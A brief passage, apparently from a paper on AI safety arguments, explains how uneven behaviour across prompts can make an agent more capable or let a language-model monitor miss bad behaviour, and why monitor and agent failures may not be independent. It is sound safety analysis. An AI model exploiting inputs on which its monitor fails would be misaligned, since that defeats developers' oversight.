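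Uneven response threatens each of these assumptions, since a prompt that nobody tried may make the agent more capable or cause a monitoring model to miss more bad behavior. The argument can still succeed when the agent behaves badly on some prompts, as long as the safeguards hold. Some safeguards, such as cutting off network access, don't depend on language. If the monitor is a language model, the developer has to show that it doesn't fail on the same inputs as the agent, and Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence applies again.
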